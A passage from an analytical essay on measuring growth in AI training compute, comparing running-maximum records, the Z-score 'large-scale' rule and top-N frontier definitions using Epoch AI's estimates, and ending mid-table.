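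Epoch AI doesn't seem to apply the lower count to every game-playing program. Its figure for AlphaStar, 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, lies between the two estimates from hardware time, so it probably includes the compute used to play the games. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Lee, the 2016 version, with three times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

Lyzhov's stall disappears with the revised totals. The model with the most training compute at the start of 2018 becomes GNMT, Google's translation system from September 2016, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3 used 47 times as much.

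| Three years from January | Doublings according to Lyzhov | Doublings in the current table |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 10 | 4.5 |
| 2018 | less than 1 | 5.5 |

In the current table, growth was slightly faster in the second period than in the first. The plateau now comes earlier. The running maximum rose by only a third from September 2016 to September 2019, then rose 36-fold over the next eight months.

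Even this plateau depends on a rough guess about GNMT's training compute. OpenAI started with a research version, whose chips and training time imply 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times more data but went through it once instead of ten times, so OpenAI estimated that it took 10 to 100 times more compute. Multiplying by the geometric mean of that range, about 32, gives 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's figure. Without this multiplier, GNMT would not have set a record.

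The slowdown Lohn reported holds up better in the current table, where the running maximum grew 9.1x a year from July 2012 to GNMT and 3.6x a year from GNMT to Grok 4. Leaving out GNMT and placing the break at AlphaGo Lee gives rates of 9.7x and 3.7x. With either break, the compute used in the largest runs has grown much more slowly since 2016 than in the early years of deep learning.

The compute figure used for AlphaGo Zero still affects the growth rate over long periods. From AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the running maximum grew 2.8x a year with AlphaGo Zero at 2 × 10²³ FLOP and 4.3x a year with the current figure.

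### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

The AlphaGo revision doesn't affect growth since GPT-3. The table follows six of the record holders since then.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth a year since the previous row | Growth a year since GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | | |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.1x | 3.1x |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.5x | 4.5x |
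| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.3x | 4.2x |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 5.0x | 4.4x |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.5x | 4.2x |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute rose by a factor of 1,613 in 5.1 years. The annual growth factor is the 5.1th root of that:

g = 1,613^(1/5.1) = 4.2

Growth between neighbouring rows ranges from 2.5x to 9.5x a year. A single step is a poor estimate of the underlying rate because it depends mostly on when two companies happened to release their models.

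Over the whole five years, the choice of method matters less. A log-linear fit through the six models gives growth of 4.5x a year. Including the list's four other records from this period (Jurassic-1-Jumbo and FLAN 137B in 2021, Minerva in 2022 and GPT-4 Turbo in 2023) raises the rate to 4.8x. A line fitted to the daily running maximum, which gives more weight to records that lasted longer, rises 4.3x a year.

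The start and end dates can affect the growth rate more than the method does. Starting at PaLM instead of GPT-3 gives 5.1x a year, and starting at GPT-4 gives 3.9x. The rate also depends on whether the period ends just before or just after a record. The day before OpenAI released GPT-4, the running maximum had grown 2.2x a year since GPT-3, and on release day that rose to 4.5x. Grok 3 likewise raised the rate from 2.9x to 4.4x.

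If the first or last compute estimate is off by a factor of k, the annual growth rate over T years is off by a factor of k^(1/T). If Grok 4's true compute were three times higher or lower than estimated, growth since GPT-3 would be 5.3x or 3.4x a year instead of 4.2x. The same error in Grok 3's estimate would make growth since Gemini 1.0 Ultra, only 14 months earlier, 12.6x or 2.0x a year.

### Predicting one record from another

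In 2024, Epoch AI tested its growth rates by starting from GPT-3 and projecting how large the biggest models would be when GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra came out. The first two rows of the table show its results. The next two use the rates it found in data up to June 2020, which were 3.2x a year for all notable models and 6.9x a year for the ten largest.

| Assumed growth a year | March 2023 (FLOP) | December 2023 (FLOP) |
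|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 5x | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3.2x | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.9x | 7 × 10²⁵ | 27 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI's estimates for the real models | 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 5 × 10²⁵ (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |

Growth of 4x to 5x a year matches both models well, but this is not an independent test, because Epoch AI derived those rates from data that included the two models. A forecaster in mid-2020 would have had only the older rates, as Epoch AI acknowledged. Those rates give a range of 2 × 10²⁵ to 27 × 10²⁵ FLOP for December 2023. The real value falls within that range, but the top is about 15 times the bottom.

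The models released since then are a fairer test. Growth of 4x to 5x a year from GPT-3 would give 2.2 × 10²⁶ to 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, and Grok 3's training used 3.5 × 10²⁶. For July 2025, the same growth would give 3.7 × 10²⁶ to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and Grok 4's training used 5.0 × 10²⁶. Both models are in the lower half of their predicted ranges.

These checks make the predictions look more accurate than they were, because they look at the running maximum only on days when it had just jumped. On the day before xAI released Grok 3, the largest model in the table was still Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which had less than a quarter of the compute that even the 4x rate predicted. Rahman and colleagues calculated in April 2024 that the largest models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP that year if growth continued at 4x. Grok 3 was the first model in the table to do so, about seven weeks after the year ended.

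### Close calls, overestimates and plateaus

Some records are uncertain because their margins are far smaller than the error range of even Epoch AI's best estimates. Minerva's total is 8% higher than PaLM's, and GPT-4 Turbo's is 5% higher than GPT-4's. AlexNet, the starting point of OpenAI's trend, isn't a record in the current table. It took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than the 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP used by a Google image model from two months earlier.

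Overestimates distort the running maximum more than underestimates do. A model whose compute is overestimated can be wrongly counted as a record holder and keep the true record holders off the list until another model exceeds its inflated figure. This may have happened with FLAN 137B, which the table lists at 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Google's chatbot model LaMDA, which started from the same base model, is listed at only 3.6 × 10²³. If LaMDA's figure is right for both, FLAN never held the record, and the record holders in late 2021 were Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, and then Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

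An underestimate usually just removes one model from the list of records, while an overestimate can raise the running maximum until a larger model passes it. Noisy estimates therefore tend to make the running maximum too high, though they affect the growth rate only if the bias changes over time. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg plots the running maximum from Epoch AI's database and warns that recent months may change as new data come in. But the AlphaGo revision changed values that were already more than six years old.

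The running maximum also reflects almost nothing that happens between records. None of the 54 models from 2024 in Epoch AI's list set a record, so the measure was flat all year. In that time, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI almost caught up with the leader, each releasing a model with more than 70% of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's compute.

The running maximum cannot fall. If every developer halved the size of its largest training runs, it would stay level, just as it does during an ordinary wait for the next large model. Only the length of a plateau can hint at such a decline, and long plateaus have ended abruptly before, as in 2019. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the running maximum stayed at that level through December 2026, its growth since GPT-3 would drop from 4.2x to 3.1x a year, whether developers had stopped scaling up or had only stopped publishing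 enough information for an estimate.

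## Models far above the trend of their time

Sevilla and colleagues put little weight on compute records. They based their main finding about the frontier on a larger group, which they called large-scale models, that used far more compute than other models of about the same date. They measured how far each model's compute was from the average of its contemporaries, rather than from a fitted line.

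### The Z-score rule

The rule starts by taking all the models published within a set time before or after the model in question. The next step is to calculate the mean (μ) and standard deviation (s) of their log compute. The model's Z-score is the number of standard deviations by which its own log compute exceeds that mean:

Z = (log₁₀ C − μ) / s

Models with a Z of at least 0.76 are large-scale, and those between −2 and 0.76 are regular-scale. Sevilla and colleagues removed models below −2 as low outliers before fitting. They used the large-scale label only for models from late 2015 on, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo.

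Suppose that the contemporaries average 10²⁰ FLOP on the logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM. The cut-off is then

20 + 0.76 × 1.5 = 21.14

which is 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 14 times the average. The line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to all models was at about 10²⁰ FLOP in late 2017, when AlphaGo Zero came out. At the old estimate of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, AlphaGo Zero would have a Z of 2.2 in this example and pass easily. At Epoch AI's current figure of 6.5 × 10²⁰, its Z would be 0.54 and it would fail.

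The paper gives the time window as 1.5 years in one place and 2 years in another. The difference matters most at the end of the data, where there are no later models, so the newest ones are compared with models that are on average 9 or 12 months older, depending on the window. With compute growing about 4x a year, this lowers the cut-off by a factor of about three or four, and the newest models qualify as large-scale too easily. Some of them may lose that label once later models enter the database.

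### Slower growth at the top

In the paper's main results, training compute for regular-scale models doubled every 5.7 months, growing 4.3x a year. Compute for large-scale models started 100 to 1,000 times higher and doubled every 9.9 months, growing 2.3x a year. The regular-scale rate includes models from before the large-scale group existed. A separate set of fits covers the same years for both groups.

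| Models, 2016 to early 2022 | Number | Doubling time in months (95% interval) | Growth a year | Fitted compute at start (FLOP) | Fitted compute at end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale | 19 | 10.7 (7.9 to 25.6) | 2.2x | 4 × 10²¹ | 6 × 10²³ |
| Regular-scale | 60 | 5.9 (4.4 to 7.9) | 4.1x | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²² |
| All | 79 | 6.7 (4.9 to 10.0) | 3.5x | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10²² |

Read literally, these figures mean that the gap was closing fast. The large-scale line was about 1,300 times higher than the regular-scale line in 2016 and only 30 times higher in early 2022. This probably explains why the paper's abstract describes the difference as 10 to 100-fold, which fits the end of the period, while its conclusion puts it at two to three orders of magnitude, which fits the start. Compared with the line through all models, the large-scale line went from 400 to 12 times higher.

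At those rates the two lines would meet around 2027, which makes no sense for a group defined as being far above average. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) had the same problem. It reused the large-scale group, adding five newer models by eye, and estimated that training costs had grown 3.2x a year for all systems but only 1.6x for large-scale ones. Extending the fitted lines to 2030 gives a cost of $500 million for an average system and $80 million for a large-scale one. Epoch AI acknowledged that the two growth rates could not stay so far apart for long, but still considered the evidence strong enough to conclude that spending on the largest systems was growing more slowly.

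Later models don't fit the slow trend. Extending the large-scale trend line at 2.3x a year gives about 10²⁵ FLOP for July 2025, and Grok 4 used 50 times that. Models that set compute records are normally above the line, but in early 2022 the paper's trend for records was less than twice as high as its trend for large-scale models.

Sevilla and colleagues warned that the slower growth might be noise, since they had so few large-scale models. In case it was real, they suggested four possible causes:

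- The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 made hardware scarce and expensive. In Germany and Austria, graphics chips sold for up to three times the list price in 2021.
- Splitting a very large model across many chips takes specialised engineering teams.
- Budgets may have reached a limit. Google's T5 project may have cost $10 million in cloud computing, and OpenAI's known budget included $500 million in cloud credits from Microsoft.
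- Companies may have trained larger models without publishing them.

The shortage came too late to explain most of the period.

### The weight of the AlphaGo models

Much of the apparent slowdown comes from when the largest models appeared within the period. Sevilla and colleagues also split the large-scale models at AlphaZero, which DeepMind published in December 2017. Compute doubled every 3.0 months for the seven models up to that point and every 8.7 months for the fifteen from then on. Over the whole period, it doubled every 10.7 months, more slowly than in either part.

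This can happen only if compute dropped between the two parts. The first line ends at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and the second starts at 10²², a thirtieth of that. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, raise the early part of the combined line, which flattens it. Epoch AI gave this as the main reason for the slow growth in large-scale costs. It added that such extreme early models make later ones look less exceptional.

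Epoch AI has since cut its estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute by a factor of about 300, so the 2.3x rate depends partly on figures that are no longer in Epoch's database. No one seems to have published a rerun of the 2022 fit with the revised estimates.

### One group of models or two

Sevilla and colleagues thought their data could show either a single trend that grew very fast until the end of 2017 and then slowed, or a second trend that split off in late 2015 while the original one continued. They preferred the two-trend reading, partly because the single trend had failed to predict developments after 2017. They also thought companies had sharply raised their budgets for a few flagship projects, citing rough cost estimates such as $12 million for DeepMind's AlphaStar.

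Sevilla and colleagues chose the large-scale models by looking at the chart, then set the threshold to match, so the threshold isn't independent evidence that the group is distinct. In a summary on Epoch AI's website, they called the division into eras one of their "more speculative" contributions and asked how anyone could be sure that the large-scale trend was more than noise.

A single group of models could produce a similar picture. If log compute follows a bell curve, 22% of models have a Z of at least 0.76. In the paper's test of different thresholds, 20 of 83 models passed, or 24%. On a bell curve, the models above the threshold are on average 1.34 standard deviations above the mean, and the rest are on average 0.38 below it. With a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM, the distance between the two groups is

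(1.34 + 0.38) × 1.5 = 2.6 OOM

or about 400-fold. Cutting one bell curve in two would thus create a gap of two to three orders of magnitude, even if no separate class of models existed.

The split also affects the continuity between periods that Sevilla and colleagues took as support for two trends. The line for models from 2010 to 2016 ends at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, exactly where the regular-scale line begins, but they had removed the largest models only from the later period. With those models included, the later line begins at 10¹⁹ FLOP. This jump of about a factor of three is small compared with the scatter among models.

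They also tested lower thresholds:

| Threshold | Large-scale models (of 83) | Share | Share on a bell curve | Large-scale doubling time (months) | Regular-scale doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 24% | 22% | 10.3 | 6.0 |
| 0.60 | 26 | 31% | 27% | 10.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.54 | 32 | 39% | 29% | 11.6 | 6.7 |

The doubling times barely change, so the exact threshold does not explain the slow growth. But all three versions use the old estimates for the AlphaGo models.

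Twelve models fall between 0.54 and 0.76, about twice as many as expected from a normal distribution. If large-scale models were a separate class, few should fall near the boundary. With a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM, this band covers a factor of only about two in compute, and Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be accurate to within about that factor. They listed 13 models that could reasonably be placed on either side of the boundary, including Megatron-LM, OpenAI Five, Turing NLG and DALL-E.

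The change in budgets is better evidence for a distinct group because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Companies clearly started some unusually expensive projects around 2016, but Sevilla and colleagues said that without inside knowledge they couldn't tell whether these projects were different in kind or continued the existing trend.

### How other models move the cut-off

A fixed Z threshold selects a roughly fixed share of models, so the group grows with the database. If log compute followed a bell curve, about 22 models would qualify in a database of 100, and nearly 100 would qualify in Epoch AI's current list of roughly 440. Many of those would have used far less compute than the leading models.

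Small models also affect which models count as large-scale. Suppose a model has 100 contemporaries with a mean of 10²⁰ FLOP and a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOM), and researchers then add 50 specialist models of 10¹⁸ FLOP each to the database. The mean drops by two-thirds of an OOM and the standard deviation hardly changes, so the cut-off falls from 1.4 × 10²¹ to 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Several mid-sized models might now count as large-scale even though no one has trained a larger model.

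A cluster of very large models has the opposite effect. If 20 contemporaries have the same mean and standard deviation as before, adding four models of 3 × 10²³ FLOP each raises the mean to 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the standard deviation to 1.9 OOM. The cut-off rises about sevenfold to 10²² FLOP, so a model with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP no longer qualifies.

Statisticians call this masking. According to NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*, a guide from the US standards agency, several outliers can distort a test so much that it flags none of them. The Z-score rule is less vulnerable to masking because its threshold is low, but a few extremely large models can still keep moderately large ones out of the group. If this happens early in the period, the group includes only the very largest early models, so the fitted trend starts too high and rises too slowly.

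The rule also partly determines the growth rate it is meant to measure. The cut-off is at μ + 0.76s, so it rises exactly as fast as the average if the spread, s, stays constant. The group's training compute can grow faster than the average only if its members move further above the cut-off or the spread increases.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found a similar problem when they compared ways of choosing frontier models from October 2015 to the end of 2023. One method took the 20% of models furthest above the compute trend, which on a bell curve is equivalent to a Z threshold of 0.84. This set an "artificially flat floor", left out many earlier models and gave slower growth in training costs than the other methods. They preferred to choose models that were among the ten largest when released, because that choice doesn't depend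 on which smaller models the database includes.

The absence of early models may mean that the largest models were moving further above the trend. If they were, a floor at a constant distance above the trend would exclude early frontier models but admit later ones. A few changes in the database could have the same effect, however, and the paper did not test for this.

### The old rule on newer data

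In 2024, Epoch AI applied the 0.76 rule to its larger database and found growth of 3.7x a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.4x to 4.0x. The original paper found 2.3x a year, but its large-scale trend began in late 2015, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that growth among large-scale models sped up after 2022.

Whether the gap between large-scale and average models grew or shrank depends on how "large-scale" is defined. The training compute of all notable models grew 4.1x a year over the same period, so the gap shrank by about 10% a year under the old rule. The compute of the ten largest models at release grew 5.3x a year, so the gap grew by about 29% a year under that definition. Both comparisons use the same database and dates.

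The shrinking is doubtful because the interval for all notable models, 3.7x to 4.6x, overlaps with the interval for large-scale models. The rule would also produce a rate close to 4.1x if the spread among models had stayed about the same, whatever happened to the few models at the very top.

Epoch AI replaced the rule with a new definition, the ten largest models. It described this definition as simpler, less sensitive to outliers and to models with low compute, and closer to its intuitive idea of a frontier model. The last reason is weaker than the others, because the 0.76 threshold was also chosen by intuition. The old rule's sensitivity to low-compute models is a more serious flaw, because the number of small models in the database depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers have searched for them.

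The Z-score is still better at identifying projects that were unusual for their time. A model can rank among the ten largest with only slightly more compute than dozens of others, while the Z-score accounts for how much compute normally varies between models. Fixed thresholds, such as the 10²³ FLOP above which Epoch AI now calls a model "large-scale", don't adjust as training compute grows.

Errors also have a more limited effect under the Z-score rule. An overestimate distorts the cut-off only for models published within two years of it, whereas under a running maximum, an overestimated record stands until a larger model comes out. Because the Z-score rule compares each model only with its contemporaries, the measured trend can also fall if developers start training smaller models, which is impossible with a running maximum.

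## The ten largest models at release

The top-N method defines frontier models as those that were among the N largest published by their release date, and fits a line to them. Epoch AI used N = 10 for its main frontier results in 2024 and narrowed its definition to N = 5 in 2026. Increasing N widens the selection from only record-setting models, at N = 1, to eventually every notable model.

### How the ranking works

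An analyst goes through the models in order of publication and keeps a list of the N largest so far by training compute. A new model that used more compute than the smallest one on the list joins the sample and replaces that model on the list. The analyst then fits a log-linear trend over publication date to the whole sample, including models that were later replaced.

The example below uses the six largest models from January to September 2025 in Epoch AI's table of notable models. At the start of the year, the three largest were Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP), GPT-4o (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP).

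| Model | Month | Compute (FLOP) | Bar for N = 3 (FLOP) | Enters with N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | yes | yes | yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | no | no | yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | no | yes | yes |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | no | yes | yes |
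| Grok 4 | July | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | yes | yes | yes |
| Qwen3-Max | September | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | no | no | no |

GPT-4.5 used four times as much compute as any model from before 2025. It appears in a top-three or top-ten sample but not in the running maximum, because it never held the compute record.

Some influential models were not among the ten largest at release. Google's BERT-Large used 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP in October 2018, when a model needed 4.4 × 10²⁰ to enter the top ten. DeepSeek-V3 used one-sixth of the compute needed in December 2024.

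The line is fitted to models as they enter the top ten, so each model counts once. GPT-3, for example, is a single data point even though it stayed among the ten largest from May 2020 to March 2022. Periods with more entrants have more influence on the fit. Thirteen models entered in 2019 and only two in 2018. The compute needed to enter the top ten also never falls, so if developers went back to smaller training runs, no new models would enter and the sample would have a gap instead of showing the decline.

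### The first years

The first ten models in the ranking make the top ten automatically, whatever their size. If the ranking starts in 2010, the first 21 models in the current table all make it, including a traffic-sign classifier that took 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the record at the time. The first to miss it is a translation model from the University of Oxford in October 2013.

The early part of the sample therefore represents the average notable model and the later part represents the largest ones, which can make the line too steep. In principle, the line would rise steeply even if compute had not grown since 2010 and had only varied at random, with the scatter of 1.8 orders of magnitude (OOM) found around the trend for all notable models. The first ten models to enter the sample would be ordinary ones. Once the database held 440 models, a new model would have to be in the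 top 2% to enter the sample. On a bell curve, models that large are on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, or 4.3 OOM.

When compute is actually growing, the effect fades after a few years, because older models soon become too small to rank in the top ten and the threshold for entry depends on recent releases. The early years still affect the estimated growth rate. Of the roughly 440 models in the current table, 128 were in the top ten at release, and a line fitted to their training compute rises 5.0x a year. Leaving out those released from 2010 to 2013 lowers the rate to 4.5x. Some of that difference may reflect faster growth in compute during the first years of deep learning.

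### The break around 2018

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found that the training compute of the ten largest models at release grew 5.3x a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 4.9x to 5.7x. The interval is narrow despite the small sample because these models lie much closer to their trend line than notable models do overall. In cross-validation, the typical error was a factor of about 7, compared with 64 for all notable models.

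A single growth rate fits these years poorly, however. Epoch AI compared a straight line with lines that have a kink or a jump, as it had for all notable models. This time it ran the comparison both with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which it treated as outliers. Lower BIC scores are better, but they are comparable only within each half of the table.

| AlphaGo models | Shape | BIC | Break | Growth a year after the break (90% interval) |
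|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | Straight line | 239.3 | | 5.3x throughout |
| Included | Kink | 201.4 | January 2018 | 3.3x (2.8x to 4.1x) |
| Included | Jump | 195.1 | June 2018 | 4.4x (3.7x to 5.3x) |
| Left out | Straight line | 222.4 | | 5.3x throughout |
| Left out | Kink | 201.5 | January 2018 | 4.2x (3.6x to 4.9x) |
| Left out | Jump | 203.2 | August 2018 | 4.8x (3.8x to 6.0x) |

Both broken lines did better than the straight line in every random resample of the data. A hyperbolic curve did worse than the straight line. This result is much clearer than the one for all notable models, where no single shape did best.

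Epoch AI prefers the kinked line fitted without the AlphaGo models, which gives growth of 4.2x a year since about 2018. The interval for the date of the kink runs from October 2016 to August 2019, and Epoch AI calls it an 80% interval in the text and a 90% interval in the appendix. With the AlphaGo models included, Epoch AI reports 3.3x in the text. That figure comes from the kinked line, but the line with a jump, which gives 4.4x, has a better score in Epoch AI's own comparison. Leaving out the two models barely changes the recent rate if the best-scoring shape is used each time. The choice of shape matters more. Over five years, growth of 3.3x a year multiplies compute by about 400, and growth of 4.8x multiplies it by about 2,500.

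Epoch AI has since lowered its compute estimates for the two AlphaGo models enough that they are no longer outliers. The slowdown still appears in the current table. A trend line fitted to the models that ranked in the top ten at release, with a change in slope at the start of 2018, rises 5.8x a year before that date and 4.4x a year after it.

The apparent slowdown may depend partly on the first years of the ranking. A line fitted to the 26 models that entered from 2014 to 2017 rises about 4.6x a year, and one fitted to those that entered since 2018 rises 4.8x. With so few models, the earlier rate could be anywhere from about 3x to 8x, so this does not rule out a slowdown. The running maximum also grew more slowly after 2016, which suggests that part of the slowdown is real. But the strong statistical preference for a break is probably due in part to the small models that entered the list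 before 2014.

Epoch AI offered, with low confidence, one explanation for a real slowdown. Until about 2018, experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly by using more existing graphics chips. Going beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build. The revised records fit this explanation in one respect, because the running maximum stayed just below 10²² FLOP from September 2016 until September 2019.

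In Epoch AI's data, the training compute of top-ten models has grown 4.2x a year since 2018, with an 80% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. This growth came from three sources. The number of chips in a training run grew 1.7x a year, training time 1.5x and the speed of each chip 1.4x. These rates multiply to only 3.6x because many models lack data on one or more of them. For models with data on all three, the combined rate was 4.3x.

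### Why the choice of N matters little

Epoch AI repeated the 2024 fit for every N from 5 to 20. Growth ranged from 5.15x a year at N = 11 to 5.44x at N = 17, and each rate is well inside the other's interval. A line with a jump beat the straight line at every N. In the later analysis of chips and training time, Epoch AI tried N = 5, 10 and 15 and found no statistically significant differences in growth. The sources of growth shifted slightly, with the number of chips accounting for 48% of it in the top five and 40% in the top ten. Cottier and colleagues also tested the method on training costs and found similar growth for N = 3, 5, 10 and 20.

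One reason for the stability is that the samples overlap. Every model that enters the top five also enters the top ten. Of the 20 models that entered the top ten between January 2024 and September 2025, 13 entered the top five as well. The other reason is that changing N mostly moves the line up or down. If C₁ is the compute of the largest model and Cₙ that of the model in place N, then

log₁₀ Cₙ = log₁₀ C₁ − d

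where d is the distance between the two in OOM. As long as d stays about the same from year to year, the two lines are parallel and have the same slope.

The agreement among the sixteen versions is weak evidence that 5.3x a year is the right rate, because they use the same compute estimates for many of the same models. They also all begin with a period when almost every model qualifies for the top N. That period lasts longer when N is larger, which may offset slower growth further down the ranking. A large enough N must lower the rate, because training compute in a sample of all notable models grew only 4.1x a year.

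Going down to N = 1 can matter too. When Epoch AI compared language models from China with those from elsewhere, using data from January 2025, it found the following rates for the period since late 2021:

| Developer's location | Top ten | Largest model only |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2.9x | 3.1x |
| Elsewhere | 4.8x | 4.2x |

Epoch AI concluded that the trends were not highly sensitive to N. They were about as sensitive to how it fitted the line. For example, it had required at least ten models on each side of a break. When it lowered this minimum to five, the trend for models from outside China had a break in late 2019, and growth after the break was 4.4x rather than 4.8x.

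Rankings are also fairly robust to missing models. If Grok 4 were missing from the table, the largest known training run would be 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 5.0 × 10²⁶, a drop of 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would replace Grok-2 in tenth place, and the compute needed to make the top ten would fall by only 10%. Missing small models make no difference once the list has ten larger ones. The method fails only when many of the largest models are missing.

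### Language models catching up

Training compute for notable language models grew much faster than for the field as a whole. Epoch AI estimated that it grew 9.5x a year from June 2017, when Google published the transformer, to May 2024. Epoch started in 2017 because it had only 21 compute estimates for earlier language models. Training compute for the running top ten language models grew 10.0x a year over the same period.

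Most of that growth came early. Epoch AI found a break in the trend around June 2020, close to the release of GPT-3, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021. After the break, the training compute of the top ten language models grew 5.0x a year, with an interval of 3.1x to 7.3x. Epoch AI concluded that compute for language models had started low, grown quickly as the models became popular, and slowed to the frontier's growth rate once it reached the frontier.

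The size of the initial gap supports this reading. When the transformer came out, the tenth-largest language model in the current table had been trained with 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the tenth-largest model of any kind. By the end of 2020, the difference was less than a factor of two. Over that period, the training compute of the tenth-largest language model grew about 31x a year, compared with 5.3x for the tenth-largest model overall. Only one of the six models that entered the overall top ten in 2017 was a language model, but all six entrants in 2020 were.

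Language models as a group caught up, more than the single largest one did. Google's translation system GNMT was already the largest model of any kind in 2016. By 2020, many developers were training language models at that scale or above.

The growth rate after 2020 is less certain than the catch-up. A fit with a jump gives 6.7x a year and a fit with a kink gives 5.0x, and the two fit the data about equally well. The jump has a slightly better BIC (135.7 against 136.3), while the kink has a slightly smaller prediction error. Epoch AI acknowledged that growth of up to 7x a year was consistent with the evidence.

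When Epoch AI compared China with other countries, it avoided the catch-up period by selecting the ten largest models of any kind in each region before dropping those that did not process language. A small language model from 2018 could rank among the ten largest language models of its time, but not among the ten largest models overall. Among developers outside China, the training compute of the remaining models grew at a steady 4.8x a year from 2018 on, with no break around 2020.

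### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Epoch AI also applied the method to individual companies, counting models that were among a company's own ten largest at release. It grouped Google, Google Brain and DeepMind together for the whole period, although the two labs merged only in 2023. It left out Anthropic because the company had released too few models.

| Company | Period (to May 2024) | Growth a year | Interval |
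|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | from August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |
| Google DeepMind | from July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x |
| Meta | from July 2015 | 7.1x | 4.8x to 10.1x |

All three estimates are consistent with training compute growing about 5x a year, but the intervals are too wide to show whether one company scaled up faster than another. They are also consistent with OpenAI's compute growing at half or twice that rate. Epoch AI describes the interval for Meta as 80% in its summary of results and 90% in its text.

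Epoch AI looked for an acceleration at Google because Gemini 1.0 Ultra was so much larger than the company's earlier models. A fit with a jump had a better BIC than a straight line but predicted held-out models less accurately, and small changes in the method turned the apparent acceleration into a slowdown. Epoch AI therefore kept the straight line. Gemini 1.0 Ultra was consistent with Google's growth since 2012.

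### From the top ten to the top five

Epoch AI has since narrowed its definition of the frontier. Its data page described frontier models as the ten largest at release in both September 2025 and July 2026, but by October Epoch AI had changed this to the five largest. In November, 138 of the 3,731 models in the full database were labeled as frontier models, according to Epoch AI's documentation.

Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard gives a headline growth rate of 5x a year since 2020, also based on the top five models but counting only language models. An Epoch AI summary from September gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. This rate is not directly comparable with the older 5.3x, which covers all kinds of model and starts in 2010. The closest older result is the 5.0x for the top ten language models after mid-2020.

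The change of definition seems to have had little effect on the rate. In the table that runs to September 2025, a fit to top-ten entrants of any kind since 2020 gives growth of 5.1x a year. Ending the fit in May 2024 gives 4.8x, so newer models such as Grok 3 and Grok 4 have raised the rate slightly.

The dashboard figure probably describes growth up to 2025 more than growth in 2026. According to Epoch AI, compute on the top-five trend has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5x a year, this takes

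log 10,000 / log 5 = 5.7 years

which leads from the start of 2020 to the autumn of 2025. If the trend had continued to November 2026, the increase would be nearly 60,000-fold. The 10,000 is a round number, but the September summary still named Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run.

Part of the growth comes from longer training runs, which may soon reach a practical limit. Epoch AI found that training time for language models in the top five at release had grown 1.4x a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms to overtake one who started earlier. Epoch AI expected training times to reach that limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, growth of 5x a year would drop to about 3.6x, unless developers added chips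 faster.

### The compute needed for tenth place

The training compute of the tenth-largest model shows how much a developer needs to join the frontier. At the end of 2020, the tenth-largest model in Epoch AI's table was Facebook's XLM-RoBERTa, at 2.1 × 10²² FLOP. In September 2025 it was Grok-2, at 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than GPT-4 used. Over this period, the compute of the tenth-largest model grew 4.7x a year and that of the largest grew 4.8x. The largest model used about 15 times as much compute as the tenth-largest at the start of the period and about 17 times as much at the end.

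That similarity depends on the dates. In between, the ratio changed a great deal:

| Date | Largest model (FLOP) | Tenth-largest (FLOP) | Ratio |
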